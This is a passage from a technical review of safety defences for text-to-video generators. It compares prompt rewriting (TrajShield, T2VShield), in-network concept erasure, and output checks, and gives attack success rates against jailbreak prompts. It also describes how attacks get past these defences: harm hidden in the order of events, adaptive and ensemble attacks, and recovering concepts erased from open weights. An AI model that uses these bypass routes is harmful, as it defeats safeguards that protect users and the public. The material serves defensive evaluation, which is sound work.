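If no moment exceeds the threshold, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, TrajShield writes an instruction specifying what to change and what to keep. The final stage follows it, keeping the scene and every action before the trigger moment and replacing the later actions with the closest safe ones. For example, Zou and colleagues want a physical fight to become an intense verbal standoff rather than an unrelated peaceful scene.

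### The parking lot, scored

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and TrajShield gives the argument in the parking lot these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Moment | Content | Transition | Prospective | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning: the men argue | 0.1 | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Midpoint: one man squares up to the other | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The beginning has no transition score because nothing comes before it. Its maximum score of 0.3 is below the threshold and the midpoint's 0.7 is above it, so the midpoint is the trigger regardless of the ending's score. The new prompt keeps the men, the parking lot and the opening argument, but from the midpoint on, the men might keep shouting from a distance until one walks away.

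In this example, a system that averaged the midpoint's three scores instead of taking their maximum would have let the prompt through, because the average is only 0.47.

Prospective risk can also make TrajShield intervene too early. If the beginning had scored 0.6 for prospective risk, it would have become the trigger. With no earlier action to preserve, TrajShield would have rewritten the whole action sequence, including a harmless argument.

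### Results on six services

Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield on 700 plainly unsafe prompts from T2VSafetyBench, 50 in each of 14 categories. On three of the six services, they also tested a keyword blocklist, the toxicity classifier Toxic-BERT, and a language model given a general instruction to make the prompt safe. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Service | No added defence | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Generic rewriting | TrajShield |
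|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.00% | 62.34% | 45.86% | 31.29% | 15.64% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.86% | – | – | – | 18.14% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.43% | – | – | – | 17.57% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.86% | – | – | – | 18.29% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.29% | 58.71% | 34.57% | 42.18% | 16.00% |
| Sora 2 | 90.71% | 82.43% | 68.29% | 51.57% | 20.86% |

On average, TrajShield lowered the attack success rate from about 70% to 18%. The paper's text attributes the 90.71% figure to Kling, but its table shows it is for Sora 2. Three human raters judged each video, and their results for TrajShield were within two percentage points of the automated judge's.

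The gap of 16 to 31 points between TrajShield and generic rewriting is large enough to be convincing. The other two comparisons, with blocklists and toxicity classifiers, are less demanding because these are old methods suited to plainly worded prompts. When Liang and colleagues used Toxic-BERT on jailbreak prompts, it lowered the ASR on the generator CogVideoX by only about one point. Zou and colleagues did not compare TrajShield with T2VShield, its closest competitor.

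It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from forecasting. Averaged over the six services, the ASR fell from 66.6% to 14.3% in the three temporal categories and from 71.2% to 18.7% in the other 11, which is nearly the same drop. TrajShield seems to be a good general rewriter, but these results don't show a special advantage on harm that develops over time.

The baseline results for Sora 2 are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the safeguards blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category, and wrongly blocked 0.9% to 5.4% of harmless ones. OpenAI chose its own prompts and applied its own policies, and its test left out some of the benchmark's categories, such as copyright. These differences don't easily explain the results for sexual content, where the benchmark's pornography prompts succeeded 96% of the time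 but OpenAI reported blocking at least 96% of such videos. At least one of the two tests is probably a poor measure of the service. Repeating them would be difficult because the app and website closed on April 26, 2026, and the API is due to follow on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

### Disguised and real-world prompts

Zou and colleagues also tested prompts produced by four published jailbreak methods. The most effective prompts hid the harm in the order of events and reached an ASR of up to 95.14% on Sora 2. With TrajShield, the ASR stayed between about 6% and 21% for every method and service, so disguising a request gave the attacker little or no advantage over stating it plainly. This may be because the forecast makes the hidden events explicit, which lets the language model judge them. However, none of the four methods was designed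 to evade TrajShield.

A smaller test used 50 harmful descriptions from SafeWatch. TrajShield cut the share that produced harmful videos from between 20% and 48%, depending on the service, to below 6% on every service and zero on Veo and Sora 2. With only 50 prompts, the true rate on those two could still be several per cent.

### What happens when a stage is missing

Zou and colleagues removed one stage at a time and repeated the tests on Kling. Without the split into scene, actions and intent, the ASR rose from 18% to 48% for disturbing content and from 28% to 48% for misinformation. Without the risk scores and trigger moment, it rose from 18% to 70% for disturbing content and from 20% to 60% for gore.

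Removing the final rewriting stage did the most damage. In several categories, the result was worse than with no defence at all:

| Category | No defence | Full TrajShield | Without final rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 56% | 22% | 68% |
| Disturbing content | 74% | 18% | 78% |
| Illegal activities | 74% | 20% | 68% |
| Harmful sequence of actions | 28% | 12% | 64% |
| Harm that depends on context | 42% | 14% | 72% |

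Zou and colleagues conclude that the final stage is essential. But losing a safeguard should leave a service about as unsafe as it was before the safeguard was added, and here the ASR for harmful sequences more than doubled. With 50 prompts per category, a rise of 36 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The earlier stages may have spelled out harmful events that the user had left unstated, and Kling then showed them. If so, an operator should make sure that a failed rewrite leads to a refusal and that the forecast never reaches the generator.

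### Which language model does the rewriting

Both defences depend on a language model to recognise harm and rewrite the prompt to avoid it. T2VShield's attack success rate was 33.6% with a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, and between 17.8% and 19.3% with GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Better rewriting takes more computation, and even with the mid-sized LLaVA, T2VShield took about 17 seconds per prompt on an H100 data-centre GPU, including the time to check the video. A keyword filter handled 100 prompts in a tenth of a second.

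Among large models, the choice of language model matters less overall. With TrajShield on Kling, the average ASR ranged from 16.4% with GPT-4o to 19.9% with Kimi K2. But the differences within some categories were much larger. For gore, the ASR was 16% with Kimi K2 and 42% with Grok 4 Fast, while for videos of public figures it was 18% with Kimi K2 and 2% with Grok. An operator who changes the language model could therefore weaken protection in one category without seeing any change in the average.

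### Changing a request without refusing it

Users can tell when a system refuses a prompt, but if it rewrites the prompt instead, they may get a polished video of something they didn't ask for, with no sign of the change. This is a minor problem when the request was malicious, but a more serious one for a director who wants a staged fight or a safety trainer who needs to show how an accident happens.

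The usual measures don't detect unwanted changes to harmless requests. A rewriter could alter every such request and still have an over-refusal rate of zero. Zou and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well videos matched 300 harmless prompts. The score barely changed on Sora 2, from 0.715 to 0.716. On Veo it fell from 0.717 to 0.701, close to the 0.698 for generic rewriting. But those prompts describe everyday activities, and TrajShield should leave most of them unchanged. A harder test would use legitimate requests for conflict, injury or danger, and have users judge whether the videos were still what they wanted.

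The main safety test doesn't show whether rewriting is better than refusing, either. All 700 prompts were plainly unsafe, so a system that refused every prompt would have had an ASR of zero, compared with TrajShield's 18%. The case for rewriting is strongest for ambiguous prompts like the one about the parking lot, where a refusal would be unreasonable.

Some requests may have no safe version worth offering. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports the outcomes of its adversarial prompts by subject. The main model produced a safe image for 90.4% of political prompts, and the safeguards blocked 9.2%. For sexual prompts, the model produced a safe image 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. An operator could similarly rewrite prompts in some categories and refuse them in others.

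Hidden prompt rewriting is already common for reasons other than safety. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, Google's image generator Imagen by default adds detail to prompts to improve the picture, and returns the new text only if the original had fewer than 30 words. Veo has a similar tool, which customers can switch off, according to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*. Showing users the edited prompt would answer much of the objection about silent changes. These tools also create a technical problem, because if they add detail after the safety rewrite, the generator no longer receives the prompt that the defence approved.

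### One prompt, many videos

A text-to-video model starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different video each time. Cao and colleagues generated videos from the same prompts with different starting noise and counted those that passed a check of sampled frames but that a judge found harmful. For 32% of the harmful subjects they tested, two runs gave different outcomes. Among 52 prompts about harmful sequences of actions, 12.5% of the videos were counted, but 32.7% of the prompts produced at least one such video in four attempts.

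TrajShield forecasts the most probable next event. If a prompt usually leads to a harmless video but occasionally to a harmful one, the forecast may be correct even though the prompt is unsafe. A user who gets a harmless video can run the prompt again.

The outcome also depends on the generator. The same 50 prompts about harmful sequences succeeded 28% of the time on Kling and 92% on Sora 2, partly because the generators differ in capability and the services use different filters of their own. TrajShield makes its forecast without information about how a particular generator tends to continue a scene. The same forecast may therefore be too cautious for one service and miss harm on another.

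Zou and colleagues acknowledge that predicting three moments is enough for short clips but may miss events in longer or more complex ones. TrajShield also reads only the written prompt, so when a request includes an opening frame, as in *SafeGen-Bench*, its forecast would not account for that image.

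## Video generators: intervening in the network or checking the finished video

A defence that rewrites prompts, such as TrajShield, has to predict what the generator will do with them. Two other approaches respond to what the generator does, one by changing the network's calculations while the video is forming and the other by checking the finished video and blocking it if it is harmful.

Supporters of intervening in the network point out that the generator converts every prompt into vectors, including prompts that disguise a request or that no person could read. A harmful meaning has to pass through those vectors to reach the video. A defence that acts on them can weaken one idea and leave the rest of the scene alone, and it doesn't need a second language model to rewrite the prompt.

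### SAFREE and VideoEraser

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start with a list of words for an unwanted concept such as nudity. The vectors of those words define a region of the text encoder's space. SAFREE leaves out each word of the user's prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the remaining words lies from that region. If the average moves noticeably further away, the missing word was pulling the prompt towards the concept. SAFREE then replaces that word's vector p with

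$$p_{\text{safe}}=P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

where P_C picks out the part of a vector that lies in the unwanted region, and I − P_C removes it. P_I keeps the result within the range of meanings in the user's own prompt.

SAFREE uses the altered vectors for only some of the denoising steps, using them for more steps when the replacement changes the prompt a lot. With the published setting, the formula for the number of steps always gives between five and nine, so the adjustment is fairly small. On the open generator CogVideoX-5B, SAFREE cut the share of unsafe videos from 75.8% to 30.3% for sexual prompts, but only from 73.3% to 64.4% for racist ones. Racism often depends on what a scene implies, which may be harder to tie to particular words.

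Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, use a similar test to find the words responsible, then add a second stage. At each denoising step, the generator predicts the noise three times: with no prompt (ε₀), with the adjusted prompt (ε_p) and with the unwanted concept as the prompt (ε_e). VideoEraser combines the predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_0+w\left[(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_0)-\mu(\epsilon_e-\epsilon_0)\right]$$

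Here w sets how closely the video follows the prompt, and μ sets how strongly it moves away from the concept. VideoEraser calculates μ from an average over all the frames, which helps keep the video from flickering.

The second stage accounts for most of the reduction. In a test on unwanted objects, adjusting the words alone lowered the detection rate from 73.9% to 48.4%. The second stage alone lowered it to 11.9%, and both together lowered it to 3.9%.

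VideoEraser works best on concrete concepts, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A detector's recognition rate fell from 59.6% to 5.0% for five celebrities, but only from 93% to 55% for the styles of five artists. Erasing one celebrity also unintentionally lowered the recognition rate for the others from 63.3% to 48.3%.

Both methods need someone to name the unwanted concept in advance, which is difficult when the harm only develops during the scene.

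### How SafeCA works

*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026) looks for words that receive an unusual amount of cross-attention compared with words in harmless prompts, and it doesn't need a list of concepts.

They first compared 128 jailbreak prompts with 128 harmless ones, recording the activity of 28 cross-attention layers at 20 denoising steps. The difference in activity between the two groups grew as denoising went on, especially in the deeper layers. It was largest at the last step, but by then the harmful content is already in the video. SafeCA therefore acts during the first 60 steps, at the 16 layers where the groups differed most.

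For each of these steps and layers, SafeCA stores the mean μ and standard deviation s of the attention that harmless prompts produce. It also stores a threshold τ, set so that about 85% of the harmless examples fall below it. Around 64 harmless prompts were enough for stable results.

When a new prompt arrives, SafeCA calculates how unusual the attention a on each word is:

$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{s}$$

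It then calculates three gates, which are numbers that reduce a word's influence:

1. **Masking** penalises words above the threshold: $g_1=e^{-0.7\,\max(0,\,z-\tau)}$.
2. **Energy normalisation** limits the attention to within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. The gate g₂ is the limited value divided by the original one.
3. **The semantic adapter** compares the whole attention pattern with the main patterns in harmless prompts. If d is the distance from those patterns, then $g_3=1-0.05\,\sigma(d-\tau)$, where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

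SafeCA multiplies the three gates, caps the product at 1, and scales the word's key and value vectors by it. A smaller key weakens the word's match with each part of the picture, and a smaller value reduces what the word contributes where it matches.

As an invented example, suppose the harmless mean is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the threshold is 2. A word with attention of 0.16 has a z of 3, one unit over the threshold, so the first gate keeps about half its weight (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.50). The second gate limits the attention to 0.104, which is 0.65 of its original value. If the third gate is 0.97, the word keeps 0.50 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 32% of its weight.

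A word with attention of 0.12 is below the threshold, so the first gate doesn't change it, but the second gate reduces its attention to 87% of its original value. If attention on harmless words follows a bell curve, the second gate would reduce about 42% of the values. SafeCA should therefore alter many ordinary videos as well as harmful ones.

### SafeCA's results

The next table compares SafeCA with four other defences. The attack success rate (ASR) comes from 280 jailbreak prompts in T2VSafetyBench. The last column shows how similar videos from harmless prompts were to the undefended generator's, where 1 means identical.

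| Defence | ASR | Reported time | Similarity to undefended harmless video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.29% | – | 1 |
| Keyword filter | 45.36% | 0.02 s | 1 |
| VideoEraser | 43.25% | 672.7 s | 0.11 |
| SAFREE | 39.64% | 545.1 s | 0.19 |
| T2VShield | 29.73% | 17.1 s | 0.38 |
| SafeCA | 23.93% | 0.1 s | 0.34 |

SafeCA's lead over T2VShield is about 16 prompts, so some of it could be chance. But SafeCA was also ahead by six to seven points on each of two open generators, Open-Sora and CogVideo. The two defences share a lead author, which makes it less likely that a poor implementation hurt T2VShield's results.

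The times for SAFREE and VideoEraser probably include generating the video itself. VideoEraser's developers reported that generation took 1.4 times as long with it as without it. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that SAFREE lengthened one batch of videos from 43 to 64 minutes. SafeCA still adds much less time than T2VShield, 0.1 seconds compared with 17.1.

The similarity score of 0.34 means that SafeCA noticeably changes videos made from harmless prompts. The changed videos aren't necessarily worse, and they were as smooth from frame to frame as videos made without SafeCA. But Liang, Qiu and colleagues evaluated them only with automatic scores, so it is unclear whether users would be as happy with them.

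Masking alone lowered the ASR to 34.7%, adding energy normalisation lowered it to 27.8%, and the adapter accounted for the rest of the drop. The adapter's contribution is larger than expected from the formula, because with this setting it can remove at most 5% of a word's weight at any one layer and step. Small reductions may add up over 16 layers and 60 steps.

Liang, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCA may miss harm that depends on complex or long-range developments in a scene. If every word in a prompt receives normal attention, SafeCA has no suspicious word to weaken. It also needs access to the cross-attention layers, so it would have to be adapted for generators that put words and video positions into one sequence. For closed services, the researchers suggest using an open model to find the suspicious words and then rewriting the prompt, but they give only one example, on Sora.

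### Intervening only where the concept appears

A concept in a video forms gradually during denoising and occupies different parts of different frames. CleanVideo, from September 2026, therefore uses a small trained module to select when and where to intervene.

The module has three branches, which examine the forming video, the denoising step and the prompt. Each gives a value between 0 and 1, and CleanVideo multiplies them:

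$$g=g_{\text{visual}}\times g_{\text{time}}\times g_{\text{text}}$$

A prompt about a woman on a beach might give a text value of 0.9 and a time value of 0.8. If the forming picture shows no nudity, the visual value might be only 0.1, and the product is 0.07, so the video hardly changes. When g is high, CleanVideo moves the network's internal representation h towards a safe substitute, such as a clothed person:

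$$h'=h+R^{\top}\big(g\odot(Ah+b-Rh)\big)$$

R selects a few directions related to the concept, Rh is the current position along them, and Ah + b is the position the substitute should have. The generator's weights do not change.

Liao and colleagues tested several defences on sexual prompts written to evade safeguards. The table shows the share of videos in which a detector found nudity in at least one frame.

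| Defence | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 39.9% | 61.6% |
| SAFREE | 14.8% | 15.8% | 55.3% |
| VideoEraser | 9.6% | 13.9% | 34.7% |
| T2VUnlearning | 5.8% | 9.2% | 37.3% |
| CleanVideo | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7.9% |

T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the generator through an added adapter, did well on the CogVideoX models but not on HunyuanVideo. CleanVideo worked on all three.

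The differences between the defences grew when they had to remove several things at once, as a real service would. After VideoEraser erased five kinds of object separately, a classifier still found the target in an average of 13% of frames, compared with 62% when it erased all five together. For CleanVideo, the average rose only from 2.5% to 4.0%.

CleanVideo needs training prompts and a clear safe substitute for each concept. It worked well on visible blood and a narrow definition of gore, but its developers don't claim that it handles violence in general or harm that depends on context.

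*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports that erasure works best when the intervention is at a layer suited to the concept. Its method, CLEAR, chooses those layers automatically. SafeCA uses the same 16 layers for every kind of harm, so it might benefit from choosing layers for each kind.

### Checking the finished video

An output check doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request or on which random noise the generator started from. If a video is harmful, the harm should be visible or audible in it. The check also works with any generator, including a closed one. Its main disadvantage is that compute is wasted on generating videos that are then blocked.

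In the T2VShield study, Liang, Liu and colleagues tested three basic kinds of output check:

- **A frame classifier.** The system takes ten evenly spaced frames and labels each one safe or unsafe. One unsafe frame is enough to block the video.
- **A description judged as text.** A vision-language model describes the video in words, and a text classifier scores the description for pornography, violence and other risks. It also blocks descriptions that seem vague or evasive.
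- **Review by a general model.** GPT-4o receives one frame per second and gives the video a risk score from 0 to 1. The system blocks scores of 0.6 or more.

These checks took between three and five seconds per video on an H100.

### Why brief harm gets through

Checks that sample only some frames can miss harm that lasts a fraction of a second. A five-second video at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. If a check samples ten evenly spaced frames, it has a one in four chance of including any part of a harmful moment that lasts three frames. At one sampled frame per second, the chance is one in eight. A description of the whole video may also omit such a short moment.

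T2VShield's output check examines the whole video, overlapping clips of about 15 frames, and overlapping clips of about five frames. For each, it runs an image detector on sampled frames and a text classifier on a written description. If either detects harm in any of them, T2VShield blocks the whole video. Because the check samples at least one frame in every five, its samples will include any harmful content that lasts five frames or more, although the check must still recognise it as harmful.

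The check improved protection only modestly. On Open-Sora, adding it to basic prompt rewriting lowered the ASR from 51.1% to 42.2%. Adding it to T2VShield's full rewriting method stopped about a quarter of the remaining harmful videos.

Checking more frames also makes false alarms more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames, and its mistakes are independent, checking ten frames would block about 10% of harmless videos, and checking 24 would block about 21%. The real increase would be smaller because neighbouring frames look alike. Liang, Liu and colleagues measured the quality of harmless videos, but not how many the check blocked.

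The same issue affects tests of defences inside the generator. In Liao and colleagues' tests on CogVideoX-2B, VideoEraser left the unwanted object in only 9.0% of frames on average, but the object appeared at least once in 59% of videos. An average over frames can therefore make a defence look much safer than it is. The exact gap is uncertain because, for the undefended model, the average share of frames with the object (83.8%) was higher than the share of videos with any such frame (73%), which is impossible if both figures come from the same videos and detection rule.

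### SafeWatch

General-purpose models are slow when they have to read a long safety policy along with many frames, and the order of the rules can affect their verdicts. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, built a guard specifically for video to address both problems. It has four steps:

1. A small network divides the video into events, such as separate actions, and the guard takes one frame from each.
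2. The guard processes each written rule separately and in parallel, giving all of them the same position relative to the video. Changing the order of the rules therefore doesn't change the result.
3. For each rule, it keeps the parts of the frames that seem most relevant and discards the rest.
4. It describes the video, states which rules the video breaks and explains why.

The third step uses a relevance score. If Q_i is the query vector for rule i and K_j is the key vector for part j of the video, the score is

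$$r_{ij}=\frac{Q_iK_j}{\sum_k Q_kK_j}$$

This is the rule's share of the total attention all the rules give to that part. If a rule about violence gives part of a frame an attention score of 3 and a rule about nudity gives it 1, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Rules with higher average scores keep more of the video.

An operator can change SafeWatch's written rules without retraining the guard. Chen and colleagues trained it on their own dataset of two million real and generated videos, and report that it did 28.2% better than earlier video guards on that dataset's benchmark and 13.6% better on existing benchmarks. The 13.6% figure is probably a better guide, because SafeWatch had trained on videos similar to those in the first benchmark.

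Choosing frames by event is more efficient than spacing them evenly, since a long static shot needs only one frame. But the check can still miss a brief harmful act if the first step treats it as part of a longer event and takes that event's frame from another moment.

SafeWatch also takes a lot of resources to develop. *SafeLens* (2026) criticises guards of this kind for their complexity and the amount of training data they need, and proposes combining fast and slow screening instead. It still describes accurate and efficient video guards as an open challenge.

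### Nine defences on one generator

Liang, Liu and colleagues also compared nine existing defences on CogVideoX, using 280 jailbreak prompts and 300 harmless ones. The last column shows the Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much the videos made from harmless prompts differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Defence | Where it acts | ASR | Video distance |
|---|---|---|---|
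| None | – | 55.6% | 474.6 |
| Keyword filter | prompt | 44.1% | 473.5 |
| Toxicity classifier | prompt | 54.5% | – |
| Splitting up sensitive words | prompt | 47.3% | 482.3 |
| Adversarial training | generator's weights | 0.0% | 1268.0 |
| Unlearning | generator's weights | 0.1% | 1469.5 |
| SAFREE | inside the generator | 55.3% | 474.6 |
| Frame classifier | finished video | 54.9% | 485.2 |
| Description judged as text | finished video | 53.9% | 476.1 |
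| GPT-4o review | finished video | 47.2% | 473.2 |

(The paper gives a distance of 48.5 for the toxicity classifier, which is almost certainly a misprint.)

Only the two methods that changed the weights stopped nearly all the attacks, but both badly damaged harmless videos, which matched their prompts only about half as well as before. The near-zero attack success rate may therefore partly reflect a lost ability to generate videos, not selective removal of harmful content.

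The two methods train the generator differently. Adversarial training teaches it to produce a warning video when the prompt is harmful. Unlearning makes it worse at generating harmful videos while trying to preserve the rest:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$$

Each loss measures how badly the generator, with weights θ, reproduces one kind of video. The formula doesn't limit how far the second loss can rise, so training can keep improving the overall score by making the generator worse at reproducing harmful videos, even if this damages abilities it also needs for harmless ones.

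The same training worked much less well on Open-Sora. Adversarial training reduced the ASR from 52.9% with no defence to 34.3%, and unlearning reduced it to 45.2%. Both still made harmless videos worse. The near-zero ASRs on CogVideoX may be partly because the training and test prompts both came from T2VSafetyBench. However, the two methods also reduced the ASR on CogVideoX to 5% or less on harmful descriptions from SafeWatch.

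SAFREE's ASR of 55.3% is far worse than in its developers' own tests, a conflict that the next section takes up.

The output checks also did poorly. Liang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to harm that appears in only a few frames, but that can't easily explain the result for GPT-4o. They also used GPT-4o to decide which videos counted as harmful, and as an output check it let through most of the videos that it later judged to be successful attacks. Differences in the instructions, the frames or the score needed to block a video may explain this. An operator with a better-calibrated reviewer might get more from an output check than this comparison suggests.

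### When anyone can download the weights

The safety of an open generator depends heavily on who runs it. A company that offers the generator as an online service can add any of these defences, and its users can't remove them. But someone who downloads the weights can run the generator without a prompt filter or an output check.

SAFREE, VideoEraser and SafeCA offer no more protection in that case, because they leave the weights unchanged and work through extra code. CleanVideo adds a trained module, but Liao and colleagues say it does not protect against an attacker who can remove the module. When they left it in place and gave attackers access to the model's internals, two recovery methods still produced unsafe videos for 22% and 28% of prompts, compared with 47% and 61% without a defence.

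Changes to the weights stay in place when someone downloads the model. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (2026) notes that they can also require less computation to run than defences that intervene during generation, though developers have to do more work beforehand and maintain an edited version of the model. The extra work may be worthwhile for an open generator, because users can easily leave out the other defences.

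Edited weights can reveal what the developer removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) presents a method that examines an edited image or video model and identifies which concepts were erased. In most tests, it also correctly determined how many there were. A user with the weights could then focus on restoring those concepts, for example by training the model further. Editing the weights is therefore better at preventing casual misuse than at stopping a determined user.

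Developers could instead leave harmful material out of the original training data so that the generator never learns it. Xu and colleagues say that retraining an existing generator on filtered data is often too expensive, so this approach is more practical for a developer starting a new model. Even then, someone with the weights could later train the model on harmful examples.

A social network can run an output check such as SafeWatch on every uploaded video, whichever generator made it. This would not prevent someone from making a harmful video or sharing it privately, but it could limit how widely the video spreads.

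### What video services use

Commercial services usually combine several checks. OpenAI's Sora 2 System Card describes one such system in unusual detail, though OpenAI has since discontinued Sora. Classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded image before generation. After generation, other checks covered the frames and a transcript of the sound, and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies could block the video.

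At launch, OpenAI also barred users from uploading videos or images showing photorealistic people. The service blocked videos of real people unless those people had consented through a dedicated feature to the use of their likeness. A consent rule is easier to apply than a judgement about whether a portrayal is harmful, since the system only has to establish who is shown and whether they agreed. It also covers innocent-looking portrayals that the person never approved.

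Services that accept reference images or videos need guards that can take them as input. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for generators that produce both video and sound, compares nine guards and general models used as guards. Two of them read only the text even when the request includes an image or video. Three more accept images, but read only the text when the request includes a video. All five would therefore leave reference videos unchecked.

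Outside tests suggest that the safeguards of commercial services leave considerable gaps. Liang, Liu and colleagues ran jailbreak prompts on Pika, Luma and Kling, with each service's own safeguards in place, and then added other defences:

| Added defence | ASR, Pika | ASR, Luma | ASR, Kling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 28.7% | 75.5% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 21.5% | 56.6% |
| Frame classifier | 29.1% | 24.4% | 75.3% |
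| GPT-4o review | 28.4% | 22.9% | 73.7% |
| T2VShield | 14.7% | 14.2% | 9.1% |

T2VShield roughly halved the attack success rate on Pika and Luma and reduced it far more on Kling. Its prompt rewriting was probably responsible for most of the improvement on Kling, since the simpler output checks made almost no difference there. These results date from 2025, and all three companies may have changed their safeguards since then.

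The large difference between services also shows that a user can infer little from a service having filters. The test can't separate the effect of the filters from the abilities of the generators. The companies could help by publishing how many harmful requests each layer stops, as OpenAI did for its image service, and how many harmless requests it blocks.

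## Do the reported results hold against an attacker who adapts?

Most tests of these defences use attacks that predate the defence, but a real attacker can switch between attacks or design a new one to get past it. A low attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed set of attacks is therefore roughly a minimum estimate of the risk.

In work on image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack, built once the defence is final, as a necessary part of any defence proposal. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says many academic tests still don't include one and can therefore overestimate security. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an adaptive attack on text-only models got every HarmBench request past Circuit Breakers, a defence trained into the model. This result doesn't measure how often defences for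 images or video would fail, but there is little reason to expect them to do better, because an image gives an attacker more to change than a sentence does.

### Why averages understate the attacker about fourfold

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues ran 11 attacks on Qwen2.5-VL protected by the best single guard. The average ASR was about 17%, but the ensemble ASR, which counts a request as broken if any of the attacks succeeds, was about four times as high, at 66%. For every 100 requests, the 11 attacks succeeded about 187 times in total, or nearly three times per broken request.

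Reporting only the strongest attack would still undercount the requests that can be broken. After Zhang and colleagues added recovery and decoding, no single attack accounted for more than 63 to 71% of the broken requests.

A defence can also weaken every attack and still protect few requests. Suppose 11 attacks each succeed on 30% of requests, independently of one another. The share of requests that at least one of them breaks is

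$$1-0.7^{11}\approx 98\%$$

If a defence halves each attack's success rate from 30% to 15%, the ensemble ASR for an attacker who can try all 11 attacks falls only from about 98% ($1-0.7^{11}$) to about 83% ($1-0.85^{11}$).

The factor of four applies to this set of attacks and would probably grow with a larger one. The set was also slightly weaker than intended, because one attack used a language model to translate the requests. That model refused 26 of the 100, so the attack failed on those. Leaving that attack out lowers the ensemble figures by at most six points, so the effect on the results is small.

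### Two defences with conflicting scores

ECSO and SAFREE look effective in some studies and nearly useless in others. ECSO is the captioning defence, and SAFREE adjusts the prompt's vectors inside a video generator.

| Defence | Study | Model | ASR without it | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSO | JRS-Rem | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% | 31.6% |
| ECSO | *Blind, Not Weak* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89% | 86% |
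| ECSO | *Blind, Not Weak* | InternVL3-8B | 94% | 95% |
| SAFREE | T2VShield | CogVideoX | 55.6% | 55.3% |
| SAFREE | SafeCA | CogVideo | 62.14% | 36.51% |
| SAFREE | SafeCA | Open-Sora | 52.32% | 38.15% |

The choice of attacks is probably the main reason ECSO's results differ. Wei and colleagues used one kind of image attack in the JRS-Rem study, while *Blind, Not Weak* reports ensemble ASRs over 11 attacks. Five of those 11 are typed encodings, which give ECSO no picture to replace with a caption. The choice of model matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. With no defence, the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave harmful answers to only 11.1% of the requests in the JRS-Rem test, but the 11 attacks broke 89% of the requests in *Blind, Not Weak*.

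The two studies also ran ECSO differently. In the full method, the model checks its own answer, and a harmful answer that it wrongly classifies as safe goes straight to the user. Wei and colleagues left out this self-check, so their figure of 31.6% may be lower than the full method's would be.

The difference in judges is a less likely explanation. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three automatic methods did, one of which was a search for refusal phrases. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini with HarmBench's rules, under which vague answers don't count. That is probably a stricter test of whether an attack succeeded, so it should have made ECSO look better in their study, but ECSO looked worse.

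I would not call either result wrong on this evidence.

ECSO seems to protect an older model against one kind of image attack but to do almost nothing against an attacker who can switch to another kind.

The conflict over SAFREE is harder to explain, especially because the two studies share a lead author. Both describe a set of 280 jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench, so the attacks may have been similar. The generators have slightly different names and could be different versions. The best clue is that SAFREE seems to have altered harmless videos in only one of the tests. In the T2VShield test, by Liang, Liu and colleagues, harmless videos had a Fréchet Video Distance of 474.6 both with and without SAFREE. In the SafeCA test, by Liang, Qiu and colleagues, harmless videos made with SAFREE scored only 0.19 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical.

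The two teams therefore probably ran SAFREE with very different settings. SAFREE needs a list of unwanted concepts, and a list covering only nudity, for example, would do little about political or violent prompts. SAFREE's developers and the CleanVideo study both found large reductions for sexual prompts on CogVideoX, so the 55.3% looks like the outlier.

### How far the judges can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues had people label 100 stored answers and compared the labels with those of their judge, GPT-5 mini. The judge missed 23% of the answers that people considered harmful and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so the error rate on ordinary answers may be lower, but the judge's tendency to miss harmful answers suggests that the study's attack success rates are somewhat too low.

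The standard HarmBench classifier agreed with people less than GPT-5 mini did on these answers (kappa of 0.61 versus 0.68), and 15 of the 100 answers were too long for it to read. Across the study's stored answers to requests in formal logic, 27.7% would have been too long. A classifier that works well on ordinary chat can be a poor choice for judging answers to encoded attacks.

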